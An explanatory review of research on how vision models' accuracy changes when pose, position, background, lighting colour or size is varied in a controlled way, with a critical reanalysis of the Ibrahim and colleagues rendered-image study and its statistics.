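# How robust vision models are to controlled changes in pose, position, background, lighting and size

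## What a controlled-variation test measures

A controlled-variation test measures how well a computer vision model recognises an object when one property of the picture changes and everything else stays the same. The model is usually an image classifier, a program that gives each image one label from a fixed list, such as "chair" or "bus". Researchers train it on labelled pictures and then report its accuracy, the percentage of new pictures it labels correctly. A controlled-variation test compares accuracy across versions of one scene, such as a chair standing upright and the same chair lying on its side, with the same wall behind it and the same lamp above it. Since only the chair was turned, any fall in accuracy was caused by turning it.

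### What ordinary test photographs leave open

The usual test set for a vision model is a large collection of photographs not used to train it. The best-known is from ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation photographs. Average accuracy on those photographs shows how often a model errs, but not why. For example, a classifier might label a photograph of a cow on a beach "dog". The cow is far away, partly cut off by the edge of the frame, and standing on sand, while most cows in the training pictures stand on grass. The distance, the crop or the sand could have caused the error, or perhaps only the combination of all three.

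For *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022), annotators compared each validation photograph with three typical pictures of its class and marked which of sixteen properties differed. Pose and background each differed in around 80% of the photographs, so both must have differed in at least about 60%. Such annotations can show that a model's errors cluster on photographs with, for example, hidden objects, but they can't show that the model would have labelled a misclassified cow correctly in an ordinary pose, because the dataset has no matching photograph of that cow.

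*Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi, 2024) describes two further obstacles. First, most datasets record only the class of each image. CIFAR-10, a popular collection of small images, labels cats but doesn't record where each cat sits in the frame or which way it faces. Second, even when a dataset records such properties, they are often correlated. If photographers took most of its husky pictures on snow, "husky" and "snow" are nearly the same signal, and counting images can't separate them. Some values also rarely occur. *SI-Score* (Yung, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021) notes that photographers tend to put the object in the middle of the frame, a habit called photographer's bias, which leaves few off-centre objects to test on.

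### Making the pictures instead of collecting them

Controlled-variation tests use purpose-built images. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical workflow. The researcher starts with 3D models of objects and a set of environments, and picks the properties to vary, such as orientation, background or zoom. A renderer, the software that computes what a virtual camera would record, then draws the scene once for each setting. The classifier labels every image, and a log stores each label with the settings that produced the image. Because the software sets every value, two images can differ in exactly one respect.

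Yung and colleagues used a simpler method, pasting 614 objects cut out of real photographs onto 867 backgrounds. To test size, they kept each object upright in the centre and increased it from 1% to 100% of the image area in steps of one percentage point. To test location, they held the object at 20% of the area and moved it across a grid of 441 positions. This method keeps the look of real photographs, but a flat cut-out can only rotate within the image plane. A 3D model can also be turned to show an object's back or underside, where familiar objects look unfamiliar.

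A classifier trained on photographs might fail on a rendered image of a rotated chair because of the rotation, or because the whole image looks artificial. Researchers therefore check first that the model can recognise the rendered objects at all. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, designed their rendered images to be easy to classify when the object is upright. Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *PUG*, reasoned more loosely that if a model recognises the objects of a class under at least one setting, its failures on them under other settings are probably due to the changed property. That criterion seems rather weak, since a lucky guess in one of many settings would satisfy it. Comparing accuracy with that in a fixed, easy setting is more reliable, because both scores come from the same renderer and any general penalty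 for artificial images lowers both. This comparison still can't rule out that artificial images make a model more sensitive to rotation than photographs would, so tests on real pictures remain necessary.

### Factors, canonical values and instances

A factor is a property of the picture that can change while the object's class stays the same. The five factors below come from *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues, 2022), which tests them with about seven million rendered images.

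- Pose is the orientation of the object in three dimensions.
- Position is the object's place within the frame.
- Background is the picture behind the object, for instance a photograph of sky, water or a city.
- Lighting means only the hue of a spotlight. Brightness, shadows and the direction of the light are not part of it, so the factor is a good deal narrower than its name.
- Size is how large the object appears against a background that doesn't grow or shrink with it.

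Other researchers vary a different set of factors. *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset* (Leinberger, 2026) varies viewpoint, surface material, illumination, background and fog. Changing viewpoint is similar to changing pose, because moving a camera around a chair reveals the same sides as turning the chair, but in a full 3D scene moving the camera also changes what lies behind the chair.

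The canonical value of a factor is the value that dominates the training images. For pose this is normally upright, but if every training image showed a chair upside down, upside down would be canonical for that experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues chose their canonical values arbitrarily and then kept them fixed.

A class is the category the model must name, such as "chair", and an instance is one particular object of that class, such as a 3D model of a kitchen chair. One instance can appear in thousands of images. A model could do well on a rotated chair simply because its training images included that same chair, rotated. Researchers guard against this by testing on held-out instances, which are objects that were left out of training but belong to classes the model was trained on.

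### The gap, and the share of accuracy lost

The main measure is the gap:

gap = accuracy on held-out instances with a factor changed − accuracy on held-out instances at canonical values

Suppose a model correctly labels 80% of held-out objects when they are upright and 50% when they are rotated. (All numbers in this section are invented.) The gap for pose is 50 − 80 = −30 percentage points. A negative gap means accuracy fell, and a gap of zero means it did not change.

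Ibrahim and colleagues report gaps in order to control for the fact that some models are better than others at canonical images to begin with. Subtraction only does half of that job. Take a second model that scores 40% on upright objects and 16% on rotated ones. Its gap is −24 points, which looks better than −30. But it has lost 24 of its 40 points, or 60% of its accuracy, while the first model lost 30 of 80, or 37.5%. A model that starts at 20% can never show a gap worse than −20, however fragile it is. So the share of accuracy lost has to stand beside the gap whenever canonical accuracy differs much between models:

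share lost = (canonical accuracy − changed accuracy) ÷ canonical accuracy

Yung and colleagues use a relative scale, reporting accuracy at each location as a percentage of the model's accuracy at its best location. Leinberger defines both an absolute and a relative measure of degradation. Neither type of measure corrects for guessing. A fall from 80% to 50% accuracy reduces a model to chance when there are two equally common classes, but leaves it far above chance when there are fifty.

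*ImageNet-X* uses a third measure, the error ratio, which is the error rate on images with a given factor divided by the error rate on all images. A ratio of 1 for every factor would mean that errors are spread evenly. A model with 20% errors overall and 30% on unusual poses has a ratio of 1.5. The ratio can mislead in the opposite direction from the gap. A model with 5% errors overall and 10% on unusual poses has a higher ratio, 2, although its accuracy drops by 5 points instead of 10.

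### The models under test

Most of these models have two parts. An encoder turns the image into a list of numbers called features, and a classifier turns the features into a label. Encoders differ in architecture (how the network is wired) and in how researchers pretrained them, so the same architecture can appear under several names.

The convolutional network, or CNN, is the oldest of the architectures here. It slides the same small filters across the whole image, so an edge in the corner produces the same response in the early layers as an edge in the middle. This is why many people expected CNNs to cope well with changes of position. The usual representative is ResNet-50, which has fifty layers.

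*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Its attention layers let each patch use information from every other patch.

MLP-Mixer also works on patches, but uses neither convolution nor attention. Its simple layers alternate between mixing information across patches and mixing it within each patch.

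The simplest way to pretrain any of these models is supervised learning, in which people supply the correct label for every image. The labels usually come from ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.2 million training photographs, or ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million. The methods described next don't use class labels.

SimCLR, a contrastive method, makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it and shifting its colours, and trains the encoder to give the copies similar features and different photographs dissimilar ones.

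*PoseBench* (Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian, 2026) describes self-distillation as training a student network to match the output of a teacher network while the two receive different altered crops of the same image. DINO established this method, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 applied it at larger scale. iBOT, a related method, also hides some patches from the student and trains it to match the teacher's output for them.

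A masked autoencoder (MAE) hides a large fraction of an image's patches and learns to reconstruct the missing pixels. To do this well, the encoder has to retain fine spatial detail, including detail that is irrelevant to the object's class.

CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that an image and its own caption are close together in a shared feature space. It was originally trained on about 400 million image-text pairs from the web.

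### Three ways to get a label out of an encoder

An encoder alone names nothing, and the route from features to label affects the gap.

In linear evaluation, the researcher freezes the encoder's weights, runs every training image through it, and trains a linear classifier on the resulting features. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the highest total. The researcher then tests the encoder and classifier on held-out objects, first at canonical values and then with one factor changed. This method takes little compute, and high accuracy indicates that the features already separate the classes in a simple way. However, the accuracy gap between the two tests can come partly from the classifier. For example, a linear classifier trained only on upright chairs may rely on features that change when a chair is tipped over.

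Finetuning starts from the same pretrained encoder with a new classifier on top, but trains both. The training procedure repeatedly measures the model's error on a batch of training images and slightly adjusts all the weights to reduce it. The test is the same as before. Because finetuning changes the encoder, a gap after finetuning reflects both the pretraining and the new training images. Speicher and colleagues kept their encoders frozen because retraining would have altered the property they wanted to measure.

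Zero-shot classification requires no training on the task, but it needs a model such as CLIP that can compare images with text. The researcher writes a short phrase for each class; Ibrahim and colleagues used "a photo of a" followed by the class name. The text encoder turns each phrase into features, the image encoder turns the picture into features, and the model picks the class whose phrase features are closest to the picture's. The score can depend on the wording, so researchers usually try several phrasings. "Canonical" has a looser meaning here because there are no task-specific training images for one value to dominate, so it refers only to the reference setting that the researcher carried over from the other two protocols.

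### Invariance of the output and of the features

People often call a robust model invariant. Speicher and colleagues define a model g as invariant to a change t if g(t(x)) = g(x) for every image x. Here g can be the whole model or just the encoder, and the whole model can be invariant even when its encoder is not.

An encoder might have only two features, one that tracks an object's shape and one that tracks its angle. A classifier that gives the angle feature a weight of zero will output the same label however the object turns, so its output is invariant to pose even though the features are not. If the features stay exactly the same, however, no classifier built on them can change its answer. Invariance of the features is therefore the stronger property, but it isn't always desirable, because a system that estimates an object's angle needs the pose information that a classifier can ignore.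 Yeasmin and colleagues study what they call pose awareness, where similar poses give similar features and different poses give different ones.

A gap of zero is weaker evidence than either kind of invariance, because rotation can make a model stop recognizing some objects and start recognizing an equal number of others. Its answers then change while its accuracy stays the same. A useless model that answers "chair" to every image also has no gap, and it is perfectly invariant.

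Speicher and colleagues measure the invariance of features directly by comparing pairs of images that show the same object on the same background and differ only in the change under study. They average the distance between the two images' features over many such pairs, then divide by the average distance between the features of two randomly drawn images. A result of 0 means the change does not affect the features, and a result near 1 means it moves them about as far as replacing the image with a random one.

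## Early failures on unusual poses, shifts and backgrounds, 2018 to 2022

Before 2018, researchers commonly assumed that small movements of an object would not affect a CNN's output. The architecture seemed to guarantee this, because Kunihiko Fukushima had designed the neocognitron, the 1980s model that inspired modern CNNs, so that shifting a pattern would leave the final response unchanged. Training also supported this assumption, because researchers used data augmentation, the practice of randomly altering training images. They cropped each photograph at a random place and size, so the network was trained on the same object in many positions.

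### Small shifts and rotations

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated whole photographs by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to roughly a tenth of the image size. Their ResNet-50 labelled 76% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 63% after one random rotation and shift. They then tried 775 combinations of angle and shift on every photograph, and the network labelled only 31% of photographs correctly under all of them. With ten random combinations per photograph, it labelled 48% correctly every time.

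The 31% is a worst-case score, meaning that the network fails on most photographs under at least one of the tested changes, though it may still be right under most of them. Rotating a photograph also pushes its corners out of the frame, and this loss could explain some of the failures. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested networks on photographs with a black border, which kept the whole image in the frame. Accuracy still fell from 74% to 47% under random changes and to 15% in the worst case.

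Adding random rotations and shifts to the training raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs to 66%. Training on the hardest of ten random versions of each photograph raised worst-case accuracy to 53% without lowering accuracy on unaltered photographs. But these rotations and shifts move the object and its background together within the image plane and never show a new side of the object, so the results are weak evidence of how models handle changes of pose in three dimensions.

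Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested a much smaller change, a one-pixel shift. They took 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and six pretrained CNNs, and counted how often the top label changed. When they moved the crop by one pixel, the label changed for 6% of the photographs with one version of ResNet-50 and 14% with another. When they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black canvas and moved it by one pixel, the figures were 20% and 29%. They applied the same kind of small shift to every photograph rather than searching for damaging ones. The percentages measure a lack of invariance, not lost accuracy, so they can't be compared with accuracy gaps.

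### Why convolution and pooling do not guarantee invariance

The reasoning behind the old assumption is partly correct. A filter produces a map of responses, one for each position in the image. If the image shifts, the map shifts with it, and its sum stays the same apart from effects at the edges. A network that classified images from such sums alone would be invariant to position.

Most CNNs, however, save computation by subsampling, which means keeping only some of the responses, for example every second one. Suppose a filter responds only when a dog's nose lies exactly at the centre of its field of view. The sum is 1 if the nose falls on an even pixel, but 0 if it falls on an odd pixel, because the network discards that response. When a network subsamples several times, the factors multiply. In Inception-ResNet-v2, one of the six networks, the combined factor is 60 in each direction, so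 Azulay and Weiss expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

Subsampling is harmless if the response map is smooth enough. By the classical sampling theorem, the kept responses determine all the discarded ones if the sampling frequency is at least twice the highest frequency in the map. In that case

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

where r(x) is the response at position x, the xᵢ are the kept positions, and B is a fixed interpolation curve. Summing over all positions gives

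Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

with K a constant. The sum over the kept responses is then proportional to the full sum, which a shift doesn't change.

Pooling, which merges neighbouring responses, can supply the necessary smoothness by blurring the map before subsampling. But CNNs also contain nonlinear steps, which can make a smooth map sharp again. Azulay and Weiss give the example of the signal 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and the same signal shifted one place to the left. After a blur and subsampling by two, the first becomes 0, 4, 4, 0 and the second 1, 6, 1, 0. Both sum to 8. If the next step sets every value below 5 to zero, the first sum becomes 0 and the second 6.

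The experiments support this. CNNs with an added blur before subsampling still changed their prediction about 15% of the time when the photograph had an unfamiliar size. A CNN without subsampling was perfectly invariant on the small CIFAR-10 images and about as accurate as the ordinary version, at around 80%. That design seemed too computationally demanding for large photographs.

A network could still learn invariance from augmented data, even if its architecture doesn't enforce it. Azulay and Weiss found that it does so only for pictures like those it was trained on. They scored each test photograph by its similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical photographs, such as a centred close-up of a dog's face, but it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30% of the time. The photographer's bias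 in the training set therefore limits what a network can learn from augmentation. They systematically tested only changes in position and slight rescaling.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested image classifiers on rendered 3D objects. They bought about 100 detailed 3D models and kept the best 30, each from a different ImageNet class found in traffic, such as "school bus" or "traffic light". Their main classifier was Inception-v3, a CNN with 77% accuracy on ImageNet. It correctly labelled 83% of renders showing the objects in ordinary upright views, so the artificial look of the images was not the main obstacle. They then placed each object at random angles, positions and distances on a plain background. Median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%.

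The headline figure of 97% of poses misclassified mixes three factors. Some of the random distances were very long, and the correct answers clustered where the object was close to the camera, so some of the failures probably come from small size. A second experiment separates the factors better. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 random poses that the network had classified correctly and changed one setting at a time, trying 100 random values. The medians were as follows.

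| Setting changed | Share of new values misclassified | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance from the camera | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the image |
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 69% | 10.3° |
| Pitch (tipping forward or back) | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 81% | 9.2° |

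The model classified the objects correctly in these starting poses, but the poses were not necessarily canonical, and some may already have been close to ones it would misclassify. Still, the table shows that changes in rotation and size hurt performance more than changes in position.

The result for lighting is much less informative because accuracy was already around 3% and could hardly fall further. Accuracy differed between bright, medium and dark scenes by a median of at most 2.29 points per object, and Alcorn and colleagues concluded that lighting would not change their overall findings.

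They also tried to fix the failure by adding misclassified poses of the 30 objects to the training images of AlexNet, a CNN from 2012. The median error on random poses of those same objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but on seven held-out objects from the same classes it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The network had learned to recognise those particular objects in many poses, but had learned very little about recognising new objects of the same class. The training set included only one 3D model per class, so the experiment couldn't show whether a hundred per class would have worked.

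### ObjectNet, a test with real photographs

The studies so far used rendered or digitally altered images. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) asked nearly 6,000 paid workers to photograph objects in their own homes. An app told each worker which object to fetch, which of four rooms to put it in, how to turn it (50 possible rotations) and from which of three viewpoints to photograph it. The app chose these settings at random, which breaks the usual link between, say, a frying pan and a kitchen. After checks, 50,000 photographs remained, covering 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

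On the shared classes, six networks published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. Newer networks did better on both test sets, but the gap between the two scores barely shrank. The objects were mostly centred and unobstructed, and people recognised about 95% of them, so the photographs were not especially hard in other ways.

The loss doesn't seem to come only from something trivial, such as the look of phone cameras, that a quick adjustment could fix. When Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-152 on some of the new photographs (linear evaluation), accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with eight photographs per class and to 50% with 64. Earlier work on eleven other datasets had found gains of about 37 points from eight images per class.

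It is harder to say which factor caused the drop. Barbu and colleagues report that accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. However, they ranked the settings separately within each class before averaging. Each class has about 160 photographs, or only about 40 per room, and at 29% accuracy chance alone would produce a gap of something like 10 to 15 points between the best and worst of four rooms. The background figure could therefore be largely noise, though the overall drop is far too large for that. ObjectNet also has no matched pairs, such as two photographs of the same chair in the same room that differ only in rotation. Lighting and size were not controlled, and all the objects were things a person can easily move around a home.

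### CLIP and the role of training data

The most encouraging result of this period came from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP. Its zero-shot models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven unusual test sets, including ObjectNet, by up to 75%. This was a big change, because better ImageNet scores had barely narrowed that gap in previous years. But the 75% is an average over test sets that also include drawings, so the improvement can't be attributed to pose or background in particular.

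The original CLIP's robustness more likely came from its much larger and more varied training set than from learning from language, which was many people's first guess. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested the effect of language directly by training CLIP models on captioned ImageNet photographs. These models were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs, and neither came close to the original CLIP.

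### Newer architectures under single changes

Yung and colleagues used SI-Score, the set of cut-out objects on new backgrounds, to compare vision transformers with ResNets that had similar ImageNet accuracy and were trained on the same datasets. They measured accuracy at each object location, and the transformers lost much less accuracy near the edges of the image. One possible reason is that these ResNets pad the border of the image with zeros, while vision transformers don't. A finer grid of 56 by 56 locations showed no sign that the transformers' accuracy depended on where an object fell relative to the patch boundaries.

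CLIP was slightly more robust to location than a standard ResNet-50, even though the ResNet-50 was over 10 points more accurate on ImageNet. This agrees with CLIP's results on ObjectNet, but it concerns only location. At the edges, as little as a quarter of an object remained visible, so scores there reflect both the change in position and the missing parts. Yung and colleagues tested finished models without varying their training images, so they could not determine what caused the differences between models.

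In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny tested 38 networks, including CNNs, vision transformers, MLP-Mixers and CLIP, on objects rotated in three dimensions. They built an image set, ObjectPose, with 27,540 images of 17 objects, each shown on three backgrounds and turned by 11 to 349 degrees from upright. Every network was less accurate on these images than on upright views, with losses ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 points and averaging 29.5.

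Architecture and training method made little difference to this, but the amount of pretraining data mattered a lot. Networks trained on ImageNet-1k generally did worst, and those trained on ImageNet-21k did better. Noisy Student, which used 300 million images, and SWAG, which used 3.6 billion from Instagram, did best. CLIP was an exception, because it had 400 million training images but did worse than the others of that scale, perhaps because it was the only one of them not finetuned on ImageNet classes.

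The amount of data can't fully explain the ranking, since SWAG had twelve times as many images as Noisy Student but did not beat Noisy Student's best network. Noisy Student's augmentation included rotations and shears, and SWAG's did not. Network size also mattered. Of two Noisy Student networks with the same data, the one with 480 million parameters clearly beat the one with 66 million. Data, augmentation and size vary together across these networks, which other people had trained, so the ranking at most suggests which of them affect robustness.

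Abbas and Deny also combined rotation about all three axes with rescaling. The simplest guess is that a network's accuracy under both changes is the product of its accuracies under each one, and this predicted most networks' scores well. Losses grew to between 24.5 and 78.2 points, so even a network that tolerates each change fairly well can fail often when both occur.

Networks lost an average of only 5.2 points on real video frames of ten kinds of object, compared with ordinary photographs, and four networks with very large training sets lost almost nothing. But the videos were filmed by people walking around the objects, so they rarely show something like a bicycle from below. We can't tell from ObjectPose how much the losses depend on the choice of object, because it has only 17 rendered objects, one per class.

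### Errors on poses and lighting that training did cover

Most of these results fit the simple explanation that networks fail on views that were rare or absent in training. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) tested whether training on the full range of camera and light settings would solve the problem. They rendered about half a million images, 1,000 for each 3D object, and sampled the camera settings and the light's position, direction, size and colour evenly from fixed ranges. They then trained CNNs and transformers on these images and tested them on new settings from the same ranges.

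A ResNet averaged 75% accuracy on new views of the training objects and 70% on held-out instances, while a vision transformer averaged 58% and 59%. CNNs designed to resist shifts gained a few points on held-out instances. Madan and colleagues then started from correctly classified images and searched nearby camera and lighting settings, within the training range, for errors. Moving the camera produced an error in 71% of cases, with an average change in position of 1.83%. Changing the light produced one in 42% of cases, with an average change of 6.52%.

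This is a worst-case search, like the 775 combinations that Engstrom and colleagues tried. It doesn't contradict the finding that typical photographs usually survive a one-pixel shift, because a model can handle a small random change to an image and still fail on a different small change. The models' low average accuracy also makes such errors easier to find. Madan and colleagues favour the explanation that, when data have many dimensions, most examples lie near a boundary between classes, where a slightly misplaced learned boundary produces errors. In a simplified two-class problem, going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised the number of training examples needed for robustness almost a hundredfold.

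An early title of this preprint was *Small in-distribution changes in 3D perspective and lighting fool both CNNs and transformers*. Madan, Sasaki and colleagues published the journal version in 2025 as *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search*, so the 2025 paper is not a separate study of lighting. In the abstract of the retitled version, they dispute the view that dataset bias explains such errors. Their experiment shows that coverage alone was not enough to prevent the errors for these models at this scale. But every object varied across the full range from the start, with no canonical values, so the experiment couldn't measure what a model loses when only part of its training varies. Ibrahim and colleagues took up that question in 2022.

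## Seven million rendered images and the drops of eleven models, 2022

To measure what a model loses when its training images never vary, a researcher needs many different objects of each class, some for training and others for testing. Earlier rendered tests had too few. Alcorn and colleagues trained on one 3D model per class, and Abbas and Deny had 17 objects in all. Ibrahim and colleagues used 2,700 objects, 50 for each of 54 classes, from the online 3D model library 3D Warehouse. Their preprint appeared in October 2022 and the journal version in 2023.

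### The dataset

Each object had a canonical value for every factor, and one factor at a time was varied across its range while the others stayed at their canonical values. Factors that run along a scale, such as size, took 101 values each, and the background came from a set of 25. This gave 1.1 million images, or about 400 per object.

Another 3.1 million images change two factors at once, with roughly 115 images per object for each of the ten possible pairs. A last set of 2.7 million images, 1,000 per object, changes all five factors together. A full grid over five factors would need billions of images per object, so Ibrahim and colleagues picked random directions in the five-dimensional space of settings and drew values along them. The gaps below are for changes to a single factor.

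The 101 values cover size very finely but pose only sparsely, since a grid with just five steps around each of three axes would need 125 images.

Lighting again means only the colour of a spotlight, so "lighting" in the preprint's original abstract became "lighting color" in the journal version's.

### Gaps after training without variation

The eleven models are CLIP, MAE, SimCLR, and two versions each of ResNet-50, ViT, MLP-Mixer and iBOT, one pretrained on ImageNet-1k and one on ImageNet-21k. Ibrahim and colleagues trained each model to recognize the 54 classes, once by linear evaluation and once by finetuning, using only images with every factor at its canonical value. Each object yields only one such image, so the training set held at most 2,700 images, compared with the 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet-1k. The models had to have learned nearly everything about how objects look from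 other angles during pretraining.

They then tested the models on held-out instances. These are the average gaps after finetuning.

| Factor changed | Average gap of the eleven models, in points |
|---|---|
| Pose | −50.0 |
| Background | −22.1 |
| Size | −20.2 |
| Position | −6.4 |
| Lighting (spotlight colour) | −3.2 |

The 50-point loss for pose is very large, at least half of the original accuracy. It also exceeds the average loss of 29.5 points that Abbas and Deny found for rotated objects. One likely reason is that Abbas and Deny's networks had learned their classes from ordinary photographs, which contain some variety of pose, whereas these models had seen each of the 54 classes only in the canonical pose.

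As in the example of the cow on the beach, a model trained on ordinary photographs can learn to use grass as evidence for "cow". The models in this experiment could not learn such a shortcut from the task, because every training image had the same background, whatever its class. The 22-point background gap must therefore have another cause. The new scenery may change the features that the encoder computes for the whole image, or the encoder may have learned associations between objects and places during pretraining. The gap alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

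The factors have no common unit, so ranking them by their gaps describes only the five ranges tested. Position would have looked much worse if the objects had moved until they were half outside the picture, and pose would have looked better if they had turned by no more than 15 degrees. The ranking does broadly agree with the results of Alcorn and colleagues, who varied one setting at a time, using different objects and ranges, and found that rotation and distance caused more errors than position. The order is therefore probably not an accident of the design, though the ratios between the gaps shouldn't be taken seriously.

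### How many test objects there were

The published accuracies give a clue to how precise these gaps are. Besides the results without variation, Ibrahim and colleagues list about 550 canonical accuracies from runs in which some training objects varied, and nearly all of these 550 are whole multiples of 1/54, or 1.85 percentage points. For example, 77.78% is 42/54 and 90.74% is 49/54.

Over 95% of the scores are multiples of 1/54. If the test set had 270 images, five for each class, only about one score in five would be such a multiple by chance. The remaining scores lie one or more fifths of the way between two multiples, or halfway, as averages of five runs or two would. The simplest explanation is that each run was scored on 54 canonical test images, one for each class. The runs without variation probably used the same images.

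For a model with a true accuracy of 88%, the standard error of a score on n = 54 images is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.88 × 0.12/54) ≈ 0.044

or 4.4 points, so the score could easily be off by eight or nine points in either direction. The scores do jump about. In runs where 5% of the training instances varied in one factor, finetuned SimCLR had a canonical accuracy of 91% when that factor was position and 78% when it was background. That is a difference of seven images. Some of it could be a real effect of the varied backgrounds, but the other ten models show no comparable fall.

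If the same held-out objects appear at canonical and changed values, the gap between the two accuracies should vary less than either accuracy does, because an object that is hard for a model lowers both and part of the error cancels. All eleven models were tested on the same objects, so averaging over them reduces the error less than one might hope. An odd-looking chair, for example, could affect every model's results.

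The choice of learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights, creates a subtler problem. Ibrahim and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps at each of six learning rates and kept the one with the best canonical accuracy on the validation images. They were right not to tune on the changed images, which would have spoiled the test. But the canonical scores they report seem to come from the same validation images, and the highest of six noisy scores is usually a little too high. The accuracy on changed images is not inflated in this way, so subtracting it from the canonical accuracy makes the loss look larger than it is.

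How much this matters depends on the factor. The lighting gap of −3.2 points amounts to fewer than two test images, and chance in the selection could explain all of it. The position gap amounts to between three and four images, so it may be real but is imprecisely measured. The background and size gaps are too close to rank. The pose loss of 50 points is far larger than its standard error, which would be around seven points even on pessimistic assumptions about how much the objects differ.

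### The masked autoencoder and the effect of finetuning

Under linear evaluation, MAE had by far the smallest average gap, −7.2 points, but this is a floor effect and doesn't show that MAE was the most robust of the eleven models. Its accuracy on held-out objects at canonical values was only 21%. Guessing among 54 classes gives about 2%, so MAE could have lost at most 19 points, even if changing a factor had reduced it to guessing.

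The next table shows how much MAE differs from the other models under this protocol. It gives canonical accuracies for four of the eleven models. Each range covers five runs, one per factor, in which 5% of the training instances varied in that factor.

| Model | Linear, training objects | Linear, held-out objects | Finetuned, training objects | Finetuned, held-out objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 90–92% | 78–85% | 96–98% | 87–94% |
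| MAE | 52–54% | 20–28% | 96–97% | 76–83% |
| ViT-21k | 95–96% | 83–85% | 98% | 85–93% |
| ResNet50-21k | 95–96% | 78–81% | 97–98% | 85–91% |

A linear classifier on frozen MAE features correctly classified only about half of the objects it was trained on. MAE learns by filling in missing pixels, and a weighted sum of its features evidently cannot separate the classes well. After finetuning, MAE comes close to the other models at canonical values, so the pretrained model either already contained the information in some form or could at least learn it easily.

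Under linear evaluation, MAE lost 7.2 of its 21 points of accuracy, or about a third. The other ten models lost an average of 21.0 points. Their canonical accuracies were probably around 83%, judging by the runs with 5% varied instances, which would make their average loss about a quarter. MAE therefore had the smallest drop in points but a larger than average drop as a share of accuracy.

Whether finetuning seems to help or hurt also depends on this one model. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that linear evaluation is more robust than finetuning when the training images contain no variation. The averages below are calculated from their published gaps.

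| Average gap, in points | Linear evaluation | Finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven models, five factors | −19.7 | −20.4 |
| MAE alone, five factors | −7.2 | about −30 |
| Ten models without MAE, five factors | −21.0 | −19.4 |
| Ten models without MAE, pose only | −44.9 | −49.9 |
| Ten models without MAE, other four factors | −15.0 | −11.8 |

This study gives little support to the general claim that finetuning hurts robustness. Finetuning makes the average gap 0.7 points worse across all eleven models, but 1.6 points better when MAE is excluded. MAE's own gap grows from 7 to about 30 points because finetuning teaches it the task, which gives its accuracy more room to fall, so it would be strange to count the larger gap as damage. Both average differences are too small to trust with so few test objects.

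Pose looks like the exception, since its gap widens by five points after finetuning even without MAE. But finetuning also raised accuracy at canonical values. In the runs with 5% varied instances, the ten models averaged about 83% at those values under linear evaluation and 89% after finetuning. If the runs without variation were similar, accuracy on rotated objects was roughly 38% under linear evaluation (83 − 44.9) and 39% after finetuning (89 − 49.9). On that estimate, the gap widened because finetuning improved accuracy at the canonical pose, not because it made the models worse at recognising rotated objects.

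For the other four factors together, the same estimate of accuracy on changed images rises from 68% under linear evaluation to 77% after finetuning.

This does not show what happens inside the encoder. Leinberger (2026) examined features directly, using game-engine scenes, and reports that supervised finetuning often destroyed invariance that the pretrained encoder had and made models attend more to background structures. Accuracy could still stay the same or rise, because a finetuned model with less invariant features overall could draw better boundaries between classes for most of the changes in the test. The two studies also differ in their images, models and finetuning data, so I don't think either refutes the other.

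### Architecture, training objective and pretraining data

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that architecture and training method made little difference to the robustness models eventually reached, but that the amount of pretraining data mattered. They base the second conclusion on the four models that came in two versions, reporting that pretraining on ImageNet-21k consistently made them more robust than pretraining on ImageNet-1k under both protocols. For position, they found similar results in all settings.

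Their published accuracies allow a check. The table gives accuracy on held-out objects with one factor changed, averaged over the five factors, after finetuning with 5% of the training instances varied. (Accuracy in these runs is much lower than the gaps above would suggest, because showing only a few objects in varied form does harm of its own, which the next section takes up.)

| Model | Pretrained on ImageNet-1k | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k |
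|---|---|---|
| MLP-Mixer | 43.2% | 46.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.6% | 48.9% |
| iBOT | 45.4% | 48.4% |
| ViT | 48.4% | 47.2% |

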